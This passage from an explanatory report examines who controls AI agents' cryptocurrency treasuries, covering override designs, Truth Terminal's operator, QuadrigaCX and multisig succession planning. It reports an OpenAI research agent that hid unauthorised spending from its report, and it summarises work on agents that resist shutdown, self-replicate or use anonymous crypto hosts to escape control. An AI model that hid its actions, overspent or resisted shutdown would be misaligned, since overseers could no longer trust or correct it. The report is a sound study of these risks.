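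The table shows the greatest loss in three situations. In the second, a stranger tricks the agent into paying out the full $5,000 every day, and the operator notices after exactly three days.

| Arrangement | The operator tries to take the treasury | A stranger tricks the agent | The machine with the key fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps an owner's key | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | Nothing |
| No override | Nothing | $1,000,000, after 200 days | $1,000,000 |
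| Pause-only override | Nothing, though the operator can block every payment | $20,000, but the rest stays frozen until the pause ends | $1,000,000 |
| Delayed public override | $1,000,000, after seven days' notice | $55,000 | Nothing, after a seven-day wait |

The $55,000 figure follows from the earlier rule for daily caps. Three days to notice plus seven days of waiting is ten days, which can span parts of 11 calendar days. Combining the pause with the delayed override reduces the loss to $20,000, because the operator can stop payments at once and keep them stopped until the transfer.

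Seven days' public notice of a transfer protects token holders from the operator only if somebody independent can cancel it. Otherwise, holders who see a theft coming can do little except sell their tokens or hurry to court. The independent person might cancel a genuine rescue, but could not take the money.

Whether giving up the key is worthwhile depends on whether theft by the operator is more likely than a failure that only an override could repair. Suppose the chance of theft is 4% a year if the operator keeps the key, and the chance of such a failure is 5%. If theft or an unrepaired failure costs the whole $1,000,000 treasury, the average loss is $40,000 a year when the operator keeps the key and $50,000 when nobody can intervene. On these invented numbers, token holders should prefer that the operator keep the key, even if they don't fully trust the operator.

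A delayed override can do better or worse than both leaving the key with the operator and giving it up. Let *s* be the share of attempted thefts that somebody cancels during the delay, and *w* the share of failures that can wait seven days for repair. The average annual loss is then $40,000 × (1 − *s*) + $50,000 × (1 − *w*), ignoring the small chance that both disasters happen in one year. If both shares are one half, the loss is $45,000, which is worse than leaving the key with the operator. If both are three quarters, it falls to $22,500. If nobody watches for thefts during the delay, *s* is zero and the loss is at least $40,000, which is no better than leaving the key with the operator.

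Having no override makes most sense for a small treasury and a simple program that experts have examined closely. A language model that reads messages from strangers is poorly suited to this arrangement, because its failures are hard to predict and its operator will probably need to intervene.

### Why builders accept the risk

Hu and colleagues studied why people make these agents. They interviewed 13 people who had deployed them, mostly developers and founders, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed ten public recordings of talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum. One researcher sorted most of the statements into themes, and colleagues reviewed the work.

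The main motive for giving up the key was distrust of people. One developer explained that investors trust such an agent because the "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped", meaning that no insider can suddenly sell its holdings. Other participants wanted to avoid depending on a single company, or valued a public record of every vote and payment. The creator of a social app valued continuity: "People come and go, but an agent can keep executing the policy". This is a serious advantage for a treasury whose operator might die or lose interest.

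Supporters outside the study make a similar case. *The Agent Economy* envisions agents that pay for their own computing and energy. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the Flashbots forum, argues that the hardware is already good enough for demanding uses and, as its title implies, will improve. It cites the messaging app Signal, which uses TEEs to help people find their contacts, and reports that TEEs build 40% of Ethereum's blocks. Such wide use shows that the technology is practical, but it is weaker evidence that one TEE can guard a large treasury for years, because the whole treasury could be lost if the key leaked even once.

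Even without a dishonest operator, an agent may itself be dishonest, and some participants underestimated this risk. One developer claimed that AIs "are not going to trick people like humans do", but OpenAI's research agent left its unauthorised spending out of its report.

The participants did not agree on what counts as a decentralised agent, and many agents called decentralised are easy to stop. A manager at a financial service observed that the models do not run on a blockchain and that most interactions take place on centralised platforms. A game developer said that most agents stop working when someone cuts off their data or their access to outside services. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' own statement that developers cannot shut down agents on this kind of infrastructure. The statement may apply to a fully sealed agent with several independent hosts, but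 it did not apply to TEE_HEE.

Hu and colleagues describe the dilemma that a kill switch defeats the purpose of a sealed agent because it leaves a person in control. This is true of a switch that also gives access to the money, but less so of a power that can only pause payments or of Spore.fun's automatic rule. Participants also suggested compromises, such as human "counselors" who could veto risky actions, or a group that would have to approve upgrades and could freeze the agent.

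An operator who stops a sealed agent can't prove that they deleted every copy of it, for much the same reason that they can't prove they deleted a key. A developer at a cloud provider told Hu and colleagues that it is very hard to prove that an agent has shut down for good and will not start again elsewhere.

The study is good evidence about what builders hope for and worry about, but it provides little evidence about how often sealed agents fail or whether investors are safer with them. The sample had only 13 people, the researchers found some of them through referrals, and nearly all worked in the industry. None took part as an ordinary token holder, the kind of person that giving up the key is meant to protect.

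### Agents that nobody can stop

Supporters mostly compare a sealed agent with a human who might steal, whereas critics compare it with an agent that somebody can switch off. Marino and Juels group the dangers of giving agents cryptocurrency under three headings:

- **Autonomy:** Nobody may be able to prevent the agent's transactions or reverse them.
- **Anonymity:** Investigators may be unable to connect harmful activity with a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent was responsible.
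- **Automaticity:** Smart contracts pay automatically when their conditions are met, so people who would not trust an agent's promise might still work for it, including on crimes. The offer could remain open after the agent has stopped.

These dangers don't require a TEE, but sealing the agent makes the first one worse. Marino and Juels warn that if a harmful smart contract comes from an agent that is itself decentralised, it might be impossible to take down either. They also suggest treating access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in its own right, because money can buy computing power, services and human help.

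They want developers to test agents for harmful behaviour before giving them access to a blockchain. Their other proposals include spending limits, transactions that need a second signature from a trusted agent, and proof of human approval for unusual stablecoin payments. They note that many such safeguards have to be in place before the agent gets access. If the agent is sealed and gets no updates, developers can't add them later.

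Marino and Juels acknowledge several replies to their argument. Exchanges are a chokepoint, on which Denton's proposal also relies. The public ledger can help investigators, and some contracts have escape hatches. Better training may also make agents safe enough that the dangers remain mostly hypothetical, though that does little for people who rely on agents already in use.

Allen and colleagues call agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". Somebody might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape from its restricted environment and copy itself. They worry that even an agent with a harmless purpose could seek money and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. They point out that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage, and they favour limits that work beforehand, along with circuit breakers that automatically suspend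 an agent whose spending suddenly changes.

Allen and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether such agents could spread. In a study by Pan and colleagues, existing models created a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. Moving to somebody else's machine was harder. Black and colleagues found that models could complete many of the separate tasks, such as renting a server and writing a self-spreading program, but not the whole process. Customer identity checks were a particular obstacle. Allen and colleagues therefore concluded in August 2026 that models still could not replicate onto outside infrastructure.

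That conclusion may soon be outdated, and may already be too cautious. Black and colleagues published their tests in April 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that models can get into another company's computers, but it did not test whether they could set up complete copies of themselves there and keep them running. An agent could also avoid identity checks if it found a host that accepts cryptocurrency without asking who is paying. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, published in April 2026, describes agents that sustain and extend themselves without people as a near-term possibility.

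A person can make an agent hard to stop by copying it, even if the agent never copies itself. An operator could place sealed copies with hosts in ten countries, give the copies money for a year's computing and keep no override. If the agent later began to defraud people, the operator might want to help the police but be able to give them only the list of hosts.

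## When the project depends on one person

Sealed agents are rare, and more often one person runs the agent, manages its wallet and can change any part of it. Everyone else then depends on that person staying healthy and honest. Terminal of Truths, better known as Truth Terminal, is a useful case because its operator, the New Zealand artist and researcher Andy Ayrey, has publicly explained how he runs it and what he planned to do with its money.

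### How Ayrey chooses what the agent posts

Ayrey built Truth Terminal in 2024 by training Llama, a language model that Meta lets anyone download, on about 500 megabytes of text. He then gave it an account on X. He describes picking one branch of the model's output, letting the model continue from there, and picking again in Agnew's interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. If the model offers four continuations at each of five steps, it writes every word of the result, but Ayrey chooses one of 1,024 possible texts.

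When a reply seems likely to do harm, Ayrey has the model write alternatives and chooses whichever appears closest to its own wishes. He can therefore truthfully claim, as he did in October 2024, that the agent wrote all its own posts, and still have great influence over them. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* (2024) describes an agent that can post without human intervention, but Ayrey told the BBC in October 2025 that it cannot tweet without his input, according to Solana Compass' profile *Truth Terminal*.

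Some followers suspected that a person was typing the posts because of the spelling mistakes. Ayrey replied that language models make such mistakes when they predict the next piece of text. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't show who chose the posts.

Ayrey also holds some output back. Blake Dodge's profile of him in *Slop World*, a 2025 issue of the newsletter Pirate Wires, quotes him mentioning "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet". Strangers pestered the agent to promote their tokens, and one succeeded by threatening to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter that reduced its dealings with cryptocurrency. The filter was sensible, but the agent's posts could move prices, so even a well-meant change to it could cost some token holders money.

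### A wallet the agent could not use

The agent's first money came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who offered it $50,000 in bitcoin. According to *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, from the Argentine news site MDZ, the agent gave him a made-up address, and Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post before Andreessen paid. MDZ cites no source for this story, but the mistake is plausible because a language model can easily write a string of characters that looks like an address and has no known key.

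In October 2024 an anonymous person launched the GOAT token, and the agent began promoting it. Ayrey set up a wallet on the Solana blockchain to receive tokens for the agent. People sent it GOAT and many other memecoins (joke cryptocurrencies), hoping the agent would mention them. MDZ reports that the agent never got access to this wallet, and Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* also notes that the agent could not sign transactions. Marino and Juels describe the agent as having received a wallet, but in practice Ayrey was holding the tokens that people had sent for the agent.

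Outsiders overestimated the agent's wealth as well as its independence. Daily Dot traced a surge of interest to a post on X that treated the agent as worth $150 million, which was the value of a token a stranger created. The agent's own wallet held nearly $10 million on 23 October, according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong offers AI agent Truth Terminal its own crypto*.

#### Ayrey's promises

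That month Ayrey made a public statement about his financial interests, which ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* gives almost in full. He said he held 1.25 million GOAT, all of it gifts, and had passed some tokens on to friends and AI researchers. He had not traded since the price rose sharply, because he knew too much about how the agent worked to trade fairly. He would not sell until he had published a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement.

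He also confirmed that he managed the agent's wallet. He promised to move it to a trust or similar legal entity, and to leave its holdings alone until a transparent governance process was in place.

This was more disclosure than token holders usually get. They learned that the operator had a personal stake in GOAT and knew things they didn't. But nothing enforced the promises. The public ledger would show a sale from an address known to be his, but not who owned any other address.

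GOAT fell nearly 17% in the 24 hours before The Block reported on the pledge, and Fartcoin, another joke token the agent had inspired, fell more than 30%. The agent was still running, and nobody had taken its tokens.

#### Brian Armstrong's offer

On 23 October Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, asked the agent on X whether it wanted its own wallet. After an odd first reply, it wrote, "I have no personal autonomy because I have no wallet." Armstrong offered to help it set one up but said he needed to send it some private information. Ayrey joined in to tell the agent who Armstrong was and ask whether it would consider the offer. The agent had not answered when CryptoSlate published its report.

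Accepting Armstrong's offer might not have given the agent sole control, because Ayrey could probably read anything that reached the agent. To exclude him, Armstrong would have needed to send the private information to software that Ayrey could not inspect. The makers of TEE_HEE tried this arrangement at the end of the same month.

#### An attack on the operator's account

On 29 October attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and promoted a fake token. They made about $600,000 before its price collapsed, according to The Block, as cited by Solana Compass. They did not get into the agent's account or its wallets, but the team moved the funds to new wallets as a precaution.

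The attackers needed only Ayrey's social media login to exploit people's trust in his name. A spending cap or a hardware wallet would not have protected the buyers of the fake token.

### The council, the foundation and the Fartcoin sale

By December 2024, any transfer of money needed approval from Ayrey and other members of a Truth Terminal council, according to a TechCrunch report cited by Solana Compass. In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the wallets and the project's intellectual property. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) reports that he called the foundation a short-term guardianship or conservatorship while he looked for something better.

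His legal position gave him a strong reason to act. *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto* (Pandey, 2025) reports that a review had found him legally responsible for the wallet. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* adds that existing law treated the agent's holdings as his personal property.

That could have left Ayrey with a tax bill he could not easily pay. Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, values the treasury at $43 million, spread over more than 500 joke tokens. One token, BORI, accounted for over $25 million of that. A 30% tax on the total would have come to almost $13 million, and selling enough tokens to pay it might have made their prices collapse.

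At about midday GMT on 21 January, Ayrey sold part of the agent's Fartcoin privately to an anonymous buyer. According to Vasileva, he sold 15 million tokens, roughly three quarters of the holding, and about 5.1 million remained. At the price two days later, the tokens he sold would have been worth nearly $22 million on paper.

Jakobson, in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, quotes Ayrey's condition that the buyer hold the tokens "responsibly". ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) describes this as a requirement not to sell in ways that would affect market prices. Fartcoin holders could not check whether an anonymous buyer was keeping that promise. Ayrey could have strengthened the condition by putting the tokens in a contract that released them gradually, but the reports mention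 only an understanding between the parties.

Whether he kept his October promise when he sold depends on what counts as transparent governance. He had consulted the project's financial committee in early January, so he did not act alone, but the public learned of the sale only afterward. A reasonable argument for secrecy is that advance notice might have pushed the price down before the sale, but any insider could make the same argument.

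Ayrey also had a conflict of interest, because he owned GOAT himself and spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT for the agent. CoinGape reports that GOAT's price rose 16% in 24 hours, to $0.3158, and attributes the rise partly to the purchases and partly to Ayrey's plan to donate his own tokens to the agent. If he still had all 1.25 million of his tokens, their value rose by about $54,500 that day, to $395,000. Even an honest operator who has promised not to sell can face this conflict if they own the asset they choose for the treasury to buy.

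### Who controls the wallet now

The best answer is Ayrey together with a small council. The agent does not hold the keys.

The role of the legal entity is less clear. MDZ reported in 2026 that a non-profit, the Truth Collective, administered the assets. According to Solana Compass' summary, the BBC described it as a planned non-profit that would own the wallets until an AI could legally own things. In November 2026, Solana Compass noted that the project's official wiki still listed this "legal container" as in progress. The January 2025 foundation therefore seems not to have completed the transfer Ayrey promised in October 2024, at least not in its intended final form.

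The accounts above also leave unclear how the council's approval works. If each transfer needs signatures from two of three separate keys and Ayrey has only one, he can't take the treasury alone. But if the council votes and Ayrey then signs with a single key, he can ignore the vote. People who send the agent money would need to know which arrangement applies.

The amount at stake has changed too. The holdings peaked at more than $66 million in early 2025, according to figures the BBC cited from the data company Dune, and Solana Compass reports that they have since lost much of their value. Much of that loss could have happened without any theft or mistake by Ayrey, because joke tokens can lose most of their value while they sit in the wallet.

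### Failure and defection

People who rely on an operator face two risks. The operator may fail through death, illness, a lost key, a hacked account or boredom. Or the operator may deliberately defect by taking the treasury, trading on private knowledge or altering the agent for their own benefit.

The table assumes that the treasury is in stablecoins, as in the invented example, and that an associated token trades separately.

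| Event | Kind | Treasury | Token's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator dies or falls ill, and somebody else can use the key | Failure | Intact | Probably falls |
| Operator loses the only key, or dies without a backup | Failure | Visible on the ledger, but nobody can spend it | Probably falls |
| Somebody hacks the operator's social media account | Failure | Intact, unless the account also opens the wallet | May fall sharply |
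| Somebody steals the private key | Failure | Probably gone | Probably falls |
| Operator loses interest | Failure | Intact while the key is safe | Probably declines |
| Operator takes the treasury | Defection | Gone | Probably collapses |
| Operator sells tokens on private knowledge | Defection | Intact | Falls when others learn the news |
| Operator alters the agent to promote their own assets | Defection | Intact, unless the agent buys those assets | May rise first, then fall |

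Several of these events leave the treasury intact while token holders lose most of their money. Suppose the invented agent's token has a market value of $5,000,000, and the agent's operator gets bored and stops updating it. If the token's price falls by 90%, its market value drops to $500,000, while the treasury still holds $1,000,000 in stablecoins. The tokens would be worth half as much as the treasury, but their holders could not demand a share of it.

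Truth Terminal's treasury offers less protection against a loss of interest. It consists largely of tokens whose value depended on attention to the agent, so it would lose value along with the associated tokens.

#### An agent that depends on its operator

An agent can fail for ordinary reasons. Jack Parnell, a software developer in England, runs ColonistOne, an agent without a cryptocurrency wallet, for about $80 to $100 a month. "Without him, I don't run," the agent says in Hindustan Times' *Strange new world*. Parnell worries that Anthropic could stop supplying the model or that the disk with the agent's memory files could get damaged. During the interview, he reminded himself to make another backup.

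A treasury of $1,000,000 would cover a $100 monthly bill for more than 800 years, but only if a person or program could still spend the money after the operator died.

#### Defection that leaves the wallet alone

An operator can profit from private knowledge without touching the treasury. Suppose the operator owns 5% of the agent's tokens, which are worth $5,000,000 in total, and has decided to shut the agent down next week. Selling before the news came out could bring in up to $250,000, though the sale would push the price down. The buyers would bear the loss once the shutdown became public.

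Most of the technical safeguards described so far, including a multisig on the treasury, a spending cap and a sealed private key, would not stop an operator from selling tokens from a personal wallet. Ayrey's pledge not to trade addressed that danger. A contract that locks the operator's own tokens for a fixed period would be better than a pledge, but only for tokens the operator has declared.

Altering the agent is harder to detect. If it starts praising a new token, outsiders can't easily tell whether the operator changed its instructions, a stranger manipulated it, or the model happened to write that text. Dodge reports that Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, but such an offer would not give an operator permission to take the treasury, because the operator trained the agent and selects among its outputs.

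Some cases fall between failure and defection. An operator who has lost interest might keep drawing a salary from the treasury for work that nobody is doing. Each payment could look routine, and the operator might not think of it as taking the money.

### QuadrigaCX

An operator's death can also conceal an earlier theft. QuadrigaCX was a Canadian cryptocurrency exchange that its co-founder Gerald Cotten ran largely alone. He died in December 2018, and the company announced that it could not find the keys to most of its customers' cryptocurrency. It owed more than 76,000 customers 215 million Canadian dollars. The obvious explanation was that only Cotten had the keys and they were lost when he died.

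Staff of the Ontario Securities Commission, the province's financial markets regulator, rejected this explanation in a June 2020 review and found that fraud by Cotten had caused most of the losses. He had opened accounts under false names, credited them with money that did not exist, and traded against his own customers, which caused about 115 million dollars of the losses. He lost another 28 million by trading customers' assets on other exchanges without their permission, and he spent millions more on himself.

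The bankruptcy trustee had recovered only 46 million dollars. The regulator would normally have brought a case, but Cotten was dead and the company was bankrupt, so no court tested the findings.

A good backup of QuadrigaCX's keys would not have saved most of its customers' money, because most of it was already gone. People who rely on an agent's operator should therefore ask for both a plan for the operator's death and regular proof that the treasury exists. Such proof is easier to give for an agent, because anybody can read the treasury's balance on the ledger if the operator publishes its address. QuadrigaCX's customers saw only the figures on its website. A balance still doesn't show what the operator owes to others, or whether anyone can use the key.

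QuadrigaCX owed its customers specific amounts, so they could make claims in its bankruptcy. Most token holders lack this important advantage. Someone who bought GOAT on the market, for example, had no similar claim on Truth Terminal's wallet.

### Illustration 1: the value of a project that may end

The danger that one person will fail or defect lowers a project's value even before either happens. Suppose a project pays its owner the same income, *I*, at the end of every year. Just after each payment, the project has a 20% chance of ending and leaving nothing. The owner discounts future money at 10% a year, so $110 a year from now is worth $100 today.

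Let *V* be the project's value today. In a year the owner will have *I* and an 80% chance of still owning a project worth *V*. The value today is therefore

*V* = (*I* + 0.80 × *V*) / 1.10

Multiplying both sides by 1.10 and collecting the terms in *V* gives 0.30 × *V* = *I*, so the project is worth its income divided by 0.30. If there were no risk of the project ending, it would be worth its income divided by 0.10, so the risk removes two thirds of its value.

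If the project earns $150,000 a year, it is worth $500,000 instead of $1,500,000. If having a deputy who could take over reduced the yearly risk from 20% to 5%, the project's value would rise to $150,000 divided by 0.15, or $1,000,000. On these invented numbers, the owner should be willing to pay up to $500,000 for such a deputy.

The formula values a right to income, so it does not give the price of a token like GOAT, which pays its holders nothing. Buyers of such a token may also pay less if they expect the agent to disappear.

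### Illustration 2: whether the operator gains by taking the treasury

Suppose the operator of the invented agent receives that $150,000 a year. The job is worth $500,000 to them if they stay honest, but they could take the $1,000,000 treasury today. An operator who cared only about money and expected no punishment would gain $500,000 by taking it.

Keeping the job is worth more than taking the $1,000,000 treasury if the expected penalty for taking it is more than $500,000. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of getting caught, including repayment, fines, legal fees and a monetary value for time in prison. If that cost is $1,500,000 and the chance is 40%, the expected penalty is $600,000, so taking the treasury is worth $400,000, which is less than the job. If the chance is only 20%, the expected penalty is $300,000 and taking the treasury is worth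 $700,000, which is more than the job.

The operator's temptation grows as the project declines. If the operator's income falls to $60,000 a year, the job is worth only $200,000, and the expected penalty must exceed $800,000 to keep a selfish operator honest. Token holders therefore have the most reason to worry about a stablecoin treasury when interest in the agent has faded, which is also when the fewest people are watching the wallet.

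### What the two illustrations omit

The second comparison gives the operator a single choice between stealing now and never stealing, but a real operator can wait. Suppose the treasury survives the end of the project and the operator still has the key. They could run the agent honestly until it fails and then take the money. Let *W* be the value of this plan. Each year brings $150,000, an 80% chance of continuing and a 20% chance of taking $1,000,000:

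*W* = ($150,000 + 0.80 × *W* + 0.20 × $1,000,000) / 1.10

This gives about $1,167,000 before any penalty, compared with $1,000,000 for stealing immediately. The project would last five years on average, and the operator would look completely trustworthy the whole time. So a good record is weaker evidence than it seems if the operator has always earned more by waiting.

Both models assume fixed prices. A treasury in volatile tokens may be worth far less by the time a thief sells it, as happened to the stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens. Blockworks reported that one of Truth Terminal's holdings fell from over $7 million to $4.4 million within hours. An operator who stole such a treasury would also have trouble selling 500 obscure tokens without attracting attention. Volatility and the difficulty of selling make theft less profitable, but they also make the treasury less useful for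 paying the agent's bills.

The 20% risk is also fixed in the models. But suspicion that the operator will steal can scare away customers, which reduces the income and makes theft more attractive. An operator can also take small amounts over many years. One who owned $600,000 of the associated token would lose most of that value by taking the treasury, because the token's price would collapse. A large holding can therefore discourage theft, but it also makes trading on private knowledge more tempting.

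Most people also have a conscience and want to keep their friends, which discourages stealing. A public reputation gives an operator more to lose. Ayrey runs a research lab, Upward Spiral, which had funding from two venture firms and a private backer in October 2025, according to the BBC, as cited by Solana Compass. An operator in that position who stole would endanger the lab's funding as well as the agent. An anonymous operator with no other projects has much less to lose, so token holders should give significant weight to whether they know who the operator is.

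### The case for a single operator

With so many ways for one person to fail, the obvious response is to share control. But a single operator has real advantages.

One person can act quickly. If MDZ's story is right, Ayrey corrected the false bitcoin address before Andreessen could send $50,000 to it. Owockibot's operator could disconnect the agent without waiting for a vote. A council whose members live in different countries may take a day to agree on a transfer. But a single operator can respond quickly only while awake and paying attention.

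One person is also easier to hold responsible. The review found Ayrey legally responsible for the wallet, so anyone with a complaint knew whom to pursue first, whereas members of a large group can blame each other. This helps only if the person is alive and still has money. QuadrigaCX's customers knew Cotten had been in charge, but that did little for them after he died.

The argument from artistic direction is the most convincing for an agent like Truth Terminal. Its personality began as an accident. According to Dodge, Ayrey wanted a copy of himself, but an error in his code filled the training data with moments when Claude had refused his requests. This produced a rude, attention-seeking character, which Ayrey decided to keep. A committee would probably have fixed the error and produced a duller agent. Pash took a similar risk with Lobstar Wilde when he declined to tell it what it couldn't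 do.

None of these advantages requires the operator to be able to spend the whole treasury. Ayrey can choose every post without holding a wallet key. Someone who must react quickly needs the power to pause payments, and perhaps a small balance for urgent bills. A named person can answer for the project even if large transfers need someone else's signature. The case for giving one person control is strong for editing and stopping an agent, but much weaker for signing large transfers.

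Cost favours a single signer when the treasury is small. Suppose joint control costs $5,000 a year in fees and people's time, and reduces the yearly chance of losing everything from 10% to 4%. It then prevents average losses of 6% of the treasury a year, so it pays for itself only if the treasury is larger than about $83,000. Owockibot lost about $2,100, which is less than an elaborate council would have cost to run. For the invented treasury of $1,000,000, the same arrangement would prevent average losses of $60,000 a year.

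Sharing the key would still leave the operator with considerable power over token holders. Whoever approves an agent's posts can affect the value of what thousands of people own, even if that person cannot move tokens out of the agent's wallet. According to Solana Compass, Ayrey told the BBC that he asked the model several times whether it supported GOAT before he approved the post endorsing it. GOAT's market value later passed $1 billion.

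## Sharing control and planning for succession

Sharing control of a treasury among several signers can protect it from one person's death or dishonesty, though it would not have changed what Truth Terminal posted about GOAT. The usual tool is a multisig, a wallet that needs a set number of separate keys to approve a transfer. Its contract stores the addresses of the people who may sign and the number of signatures required. One of them proposes a payment, others sign the same details, and anybody can then submit the signatures. The contract pays only if it receives enough valid signatures from different addresses on its list. The ledger shows who approved each payment, whereas an MPC signature hides this.

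### Choosing the number of keys

If a wallet has *n* keys and needs *t* of them to sign a transaction, a thief must obtain *t* keys. The signers lose access once *n* − *t* + 1 keys are gone, because fewer than *t* remain.

Suppose each key has a 5% chance of loss in a year, as in the earlier MPC example, but only a 2% chance of falling into a thief's hands. The events are again independent, and nobody replaces a lost key during the year. In a two-of-three wallet, the signers lose access if exactly two keys go missing or all three do:

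3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%

Replacing 0.05 with 0.02 and 0.95 with 0.98 gives a 0.118% chance of theft. The same method gives the other rows.

| Arrangement | Keys a thief needs | Lost keys that block access | Chance of losing access | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 1 | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Two of two | 2 | 1 | 9.75% | 0.04% |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.725% | 0.118% |
| Three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.116% | 0.008% |

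On these numbers, two of two is worse overall than a single key. For a treasury of $1,000,000, the average yearly loss is about $98,000 with two of two and $70,000 with one key. It falls to about $8,400 with two of three.

Checking the keys helps as much as adding more of them. If the signers test their keys every month and replace any lost ones, a two-of-three wallet's chance of losing access falls to about 0.065% a year, which is lower than for a three-of-five wallet with no checks.

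### When one event reaches every signer

The signers may all use the same wallet software, keep their devices in the same office or answer to the same court. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of one event that disables every signer. The chance of losing access to a three-of-five wallet then rises from 0.116% to 1.11%, and the shared event accounts for about 90% of it. For a two-of-three wallet, the chance rises to 1.72%. A four-of-seven wallet still has a 1.02% chance, and adding more keys cannot reduce it below 1%.

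A single event can also let a thief use every key. The Binance theft of October 2026, part of which came up earlier, took about $6.3 billion in total. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) explains that a signing system checks each withdrawal against the exchange's policies before it signs, so whoever controls that system needs no key. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that Binance wallets on ten blockchains had produced valid signatures for the thief within about half an hour. These wallets used different key types and signing schemes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Binance Hack Explained*. TRM concluded that the thief had probably made the signing system approve the transfers. This fits the evidence well but remains an inference, because Binance had not yet published a full explanation.

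A small project can reduce this risk cheaply if its signers use devices from different makers, live in different places and check transactions with different software. The flaw in Coldcard devices, for example, could have exposed all three keys of a group that had bought three Coldcards. Replacing one of them with a device from another maker would have protected the group better than buying two more Coldcards.

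### Timelocks

A timelock delays an action that the signers have already approved. If two signers approve raising the agent's daily cap, the contract records a fingerprint of the exact change and the earliest time it can take effect, perhaps 14 days later. Anyone watching the ledger can see the pending change. After 14 days, somebody submits the change again, and the contract carries it out if the fingerprint matches.

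A timelock, like the delayed override for a sealed agent, fails if nobody is watching or nobody can cancel. It may also not cover every function. For example, if the wallet uses a proxy whose administrator can install new code at once, a dishonest administrator can remove the timelock without waiting. Whoever sets up the wallet should therefore list every function that can move money or change a rule and check that the timelock delays each one.

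### Recovery by guardians

Guardians are people who can jointly replace an owner's lost key but can't spend with their own keys. If the owner has named five guardians and recovery needs three, it works like this:

1. The owner contacts the guardians and gives them a new address.
2. Each guardian confirms the owner's identity, preferably in person or by video, and signs a message naming that address.
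3. The contract accepts three signatures and starts a waiting period.
4. If nobody cancels, the new address becomes the owner and the old key stops working.

Guardians can mistakenly approve an impostor, who then becomes the owner, or collude to name an address of their own. The waiting period lets the real owner cancel with the old key, but a thief who has stolen that key can also cancel a genuine recovery.

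Over time, guardians also lose their own keys and don't mention it. If each guardian has a 5% chance of losing their key each year, a three-of-five group has a 0.116% chance of having too few keys to act after one year, and an 8% chance after five years without a check.

### Transfer after a period of inactivity

Unlike recovery, an inactivity transfer works without a living owner or guardians who know that the owner has died. The owner signs a short message at least once every 180 days to show that they are still active. If they miss the deadline, a successor named in the contract can claim the wallet. If the owner doesn't object within another 30 days, the contract makes the successor the new owner.

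The transfer can happen while the owner is alive but in hospital, in prison or forgetful. With an agent, the transfer is also likely to fail after the owner dies. If the contract treats any transaction as proof that the owner is alive, the agent's payments will keep restarting the countdown, and the successor won't inherit while the agent is running. The contract should accept only a signature from the owner's key as proof.

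The agent can also spend the inheritance during the wait. At $5,000 a day, it could spend all $1,000,000 in 200 days, ten days before the successor could take over. An inactivity transfer therefore needs a much smaller allowance or a session key that expires early.

### A written succession plan

A successor who inherits the treasury can't run the agent without the accounts it depends on. The operator needs to list those accounts and write down who will take them over and how.

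| Part of the agent | What the successor needs | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Server | An administrator's login and a way to pay | The bank cancels the dead operator's card and the host deletes the disk |
| Model account | A second administrator, or instructions for connecting another model | The account reaches its spending limit and nobody can raise it |
| Social media and email | Recovery codes and a second device for login codes | The codes go to the operator's locked phone |
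| Memory, instructions and software | A recent backup that somebody has restored successfully | The backup is old, or nobody knows its password |
| Treasury | A list of who holds each key and how to reach them | The plan contains a recovery phrase, so anyone who reads it can take the money |

The plan should also list the successor's tasks in order. On the first day, the successor pauses large payments and makes sure the server bill will be paid. Over the following weeks, the remaining signers replace the operator's key and the successor changes the passwords. Somebody then has to decide whether the agent should continue. A successor to Ayrey would inherit Truth Terminal's logins but would choose different posts, so an operator who chooses an agent's posts, as Ayrey does, should state whether they want it to keep running after their death.

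Most succession plans fail because they go out of date. A good way to check that a plan is complete is for the deputy to run the agent for a weekend each year, with the operator's phone off and without having to ask anyone for a password.

### Votes by token holders

Token holders could share control through a DAO, in which contracts carry out the results of votes. Each token usually gives one vote. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a study of voting rules, describes the usual process. Holders can vote themselves or delegate their votes. After a proposal has waited for a set time, the contract records everyone's balance at a single moment, and voting opens. Because the contract uses that record, nobody can vote twice by moving the same tokens to another address.

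Few token holders vote. *Concave is the New Linear* puts typical turnout at about 5% of circulating governance tokens. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an average of 6.3%, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found a rate of about 64% of voting power in a group of DAOs on the Internet Computer blockchain, but that rate counts only tokens locked up for voting, so it is not comparable with a share of all tokens in circulation.

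Many token holders cannot vote because they have not registered their tokens. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries on Ethereum, using data from September 2025. In 36 of them, holders must register their tokens before voting, and in 32 of those, holders had registered fewer than half of the eligible tokens. The sample includes Botto, an AI artist whose token holders vote on its work and had registered about two fifths of the eligible tokens.

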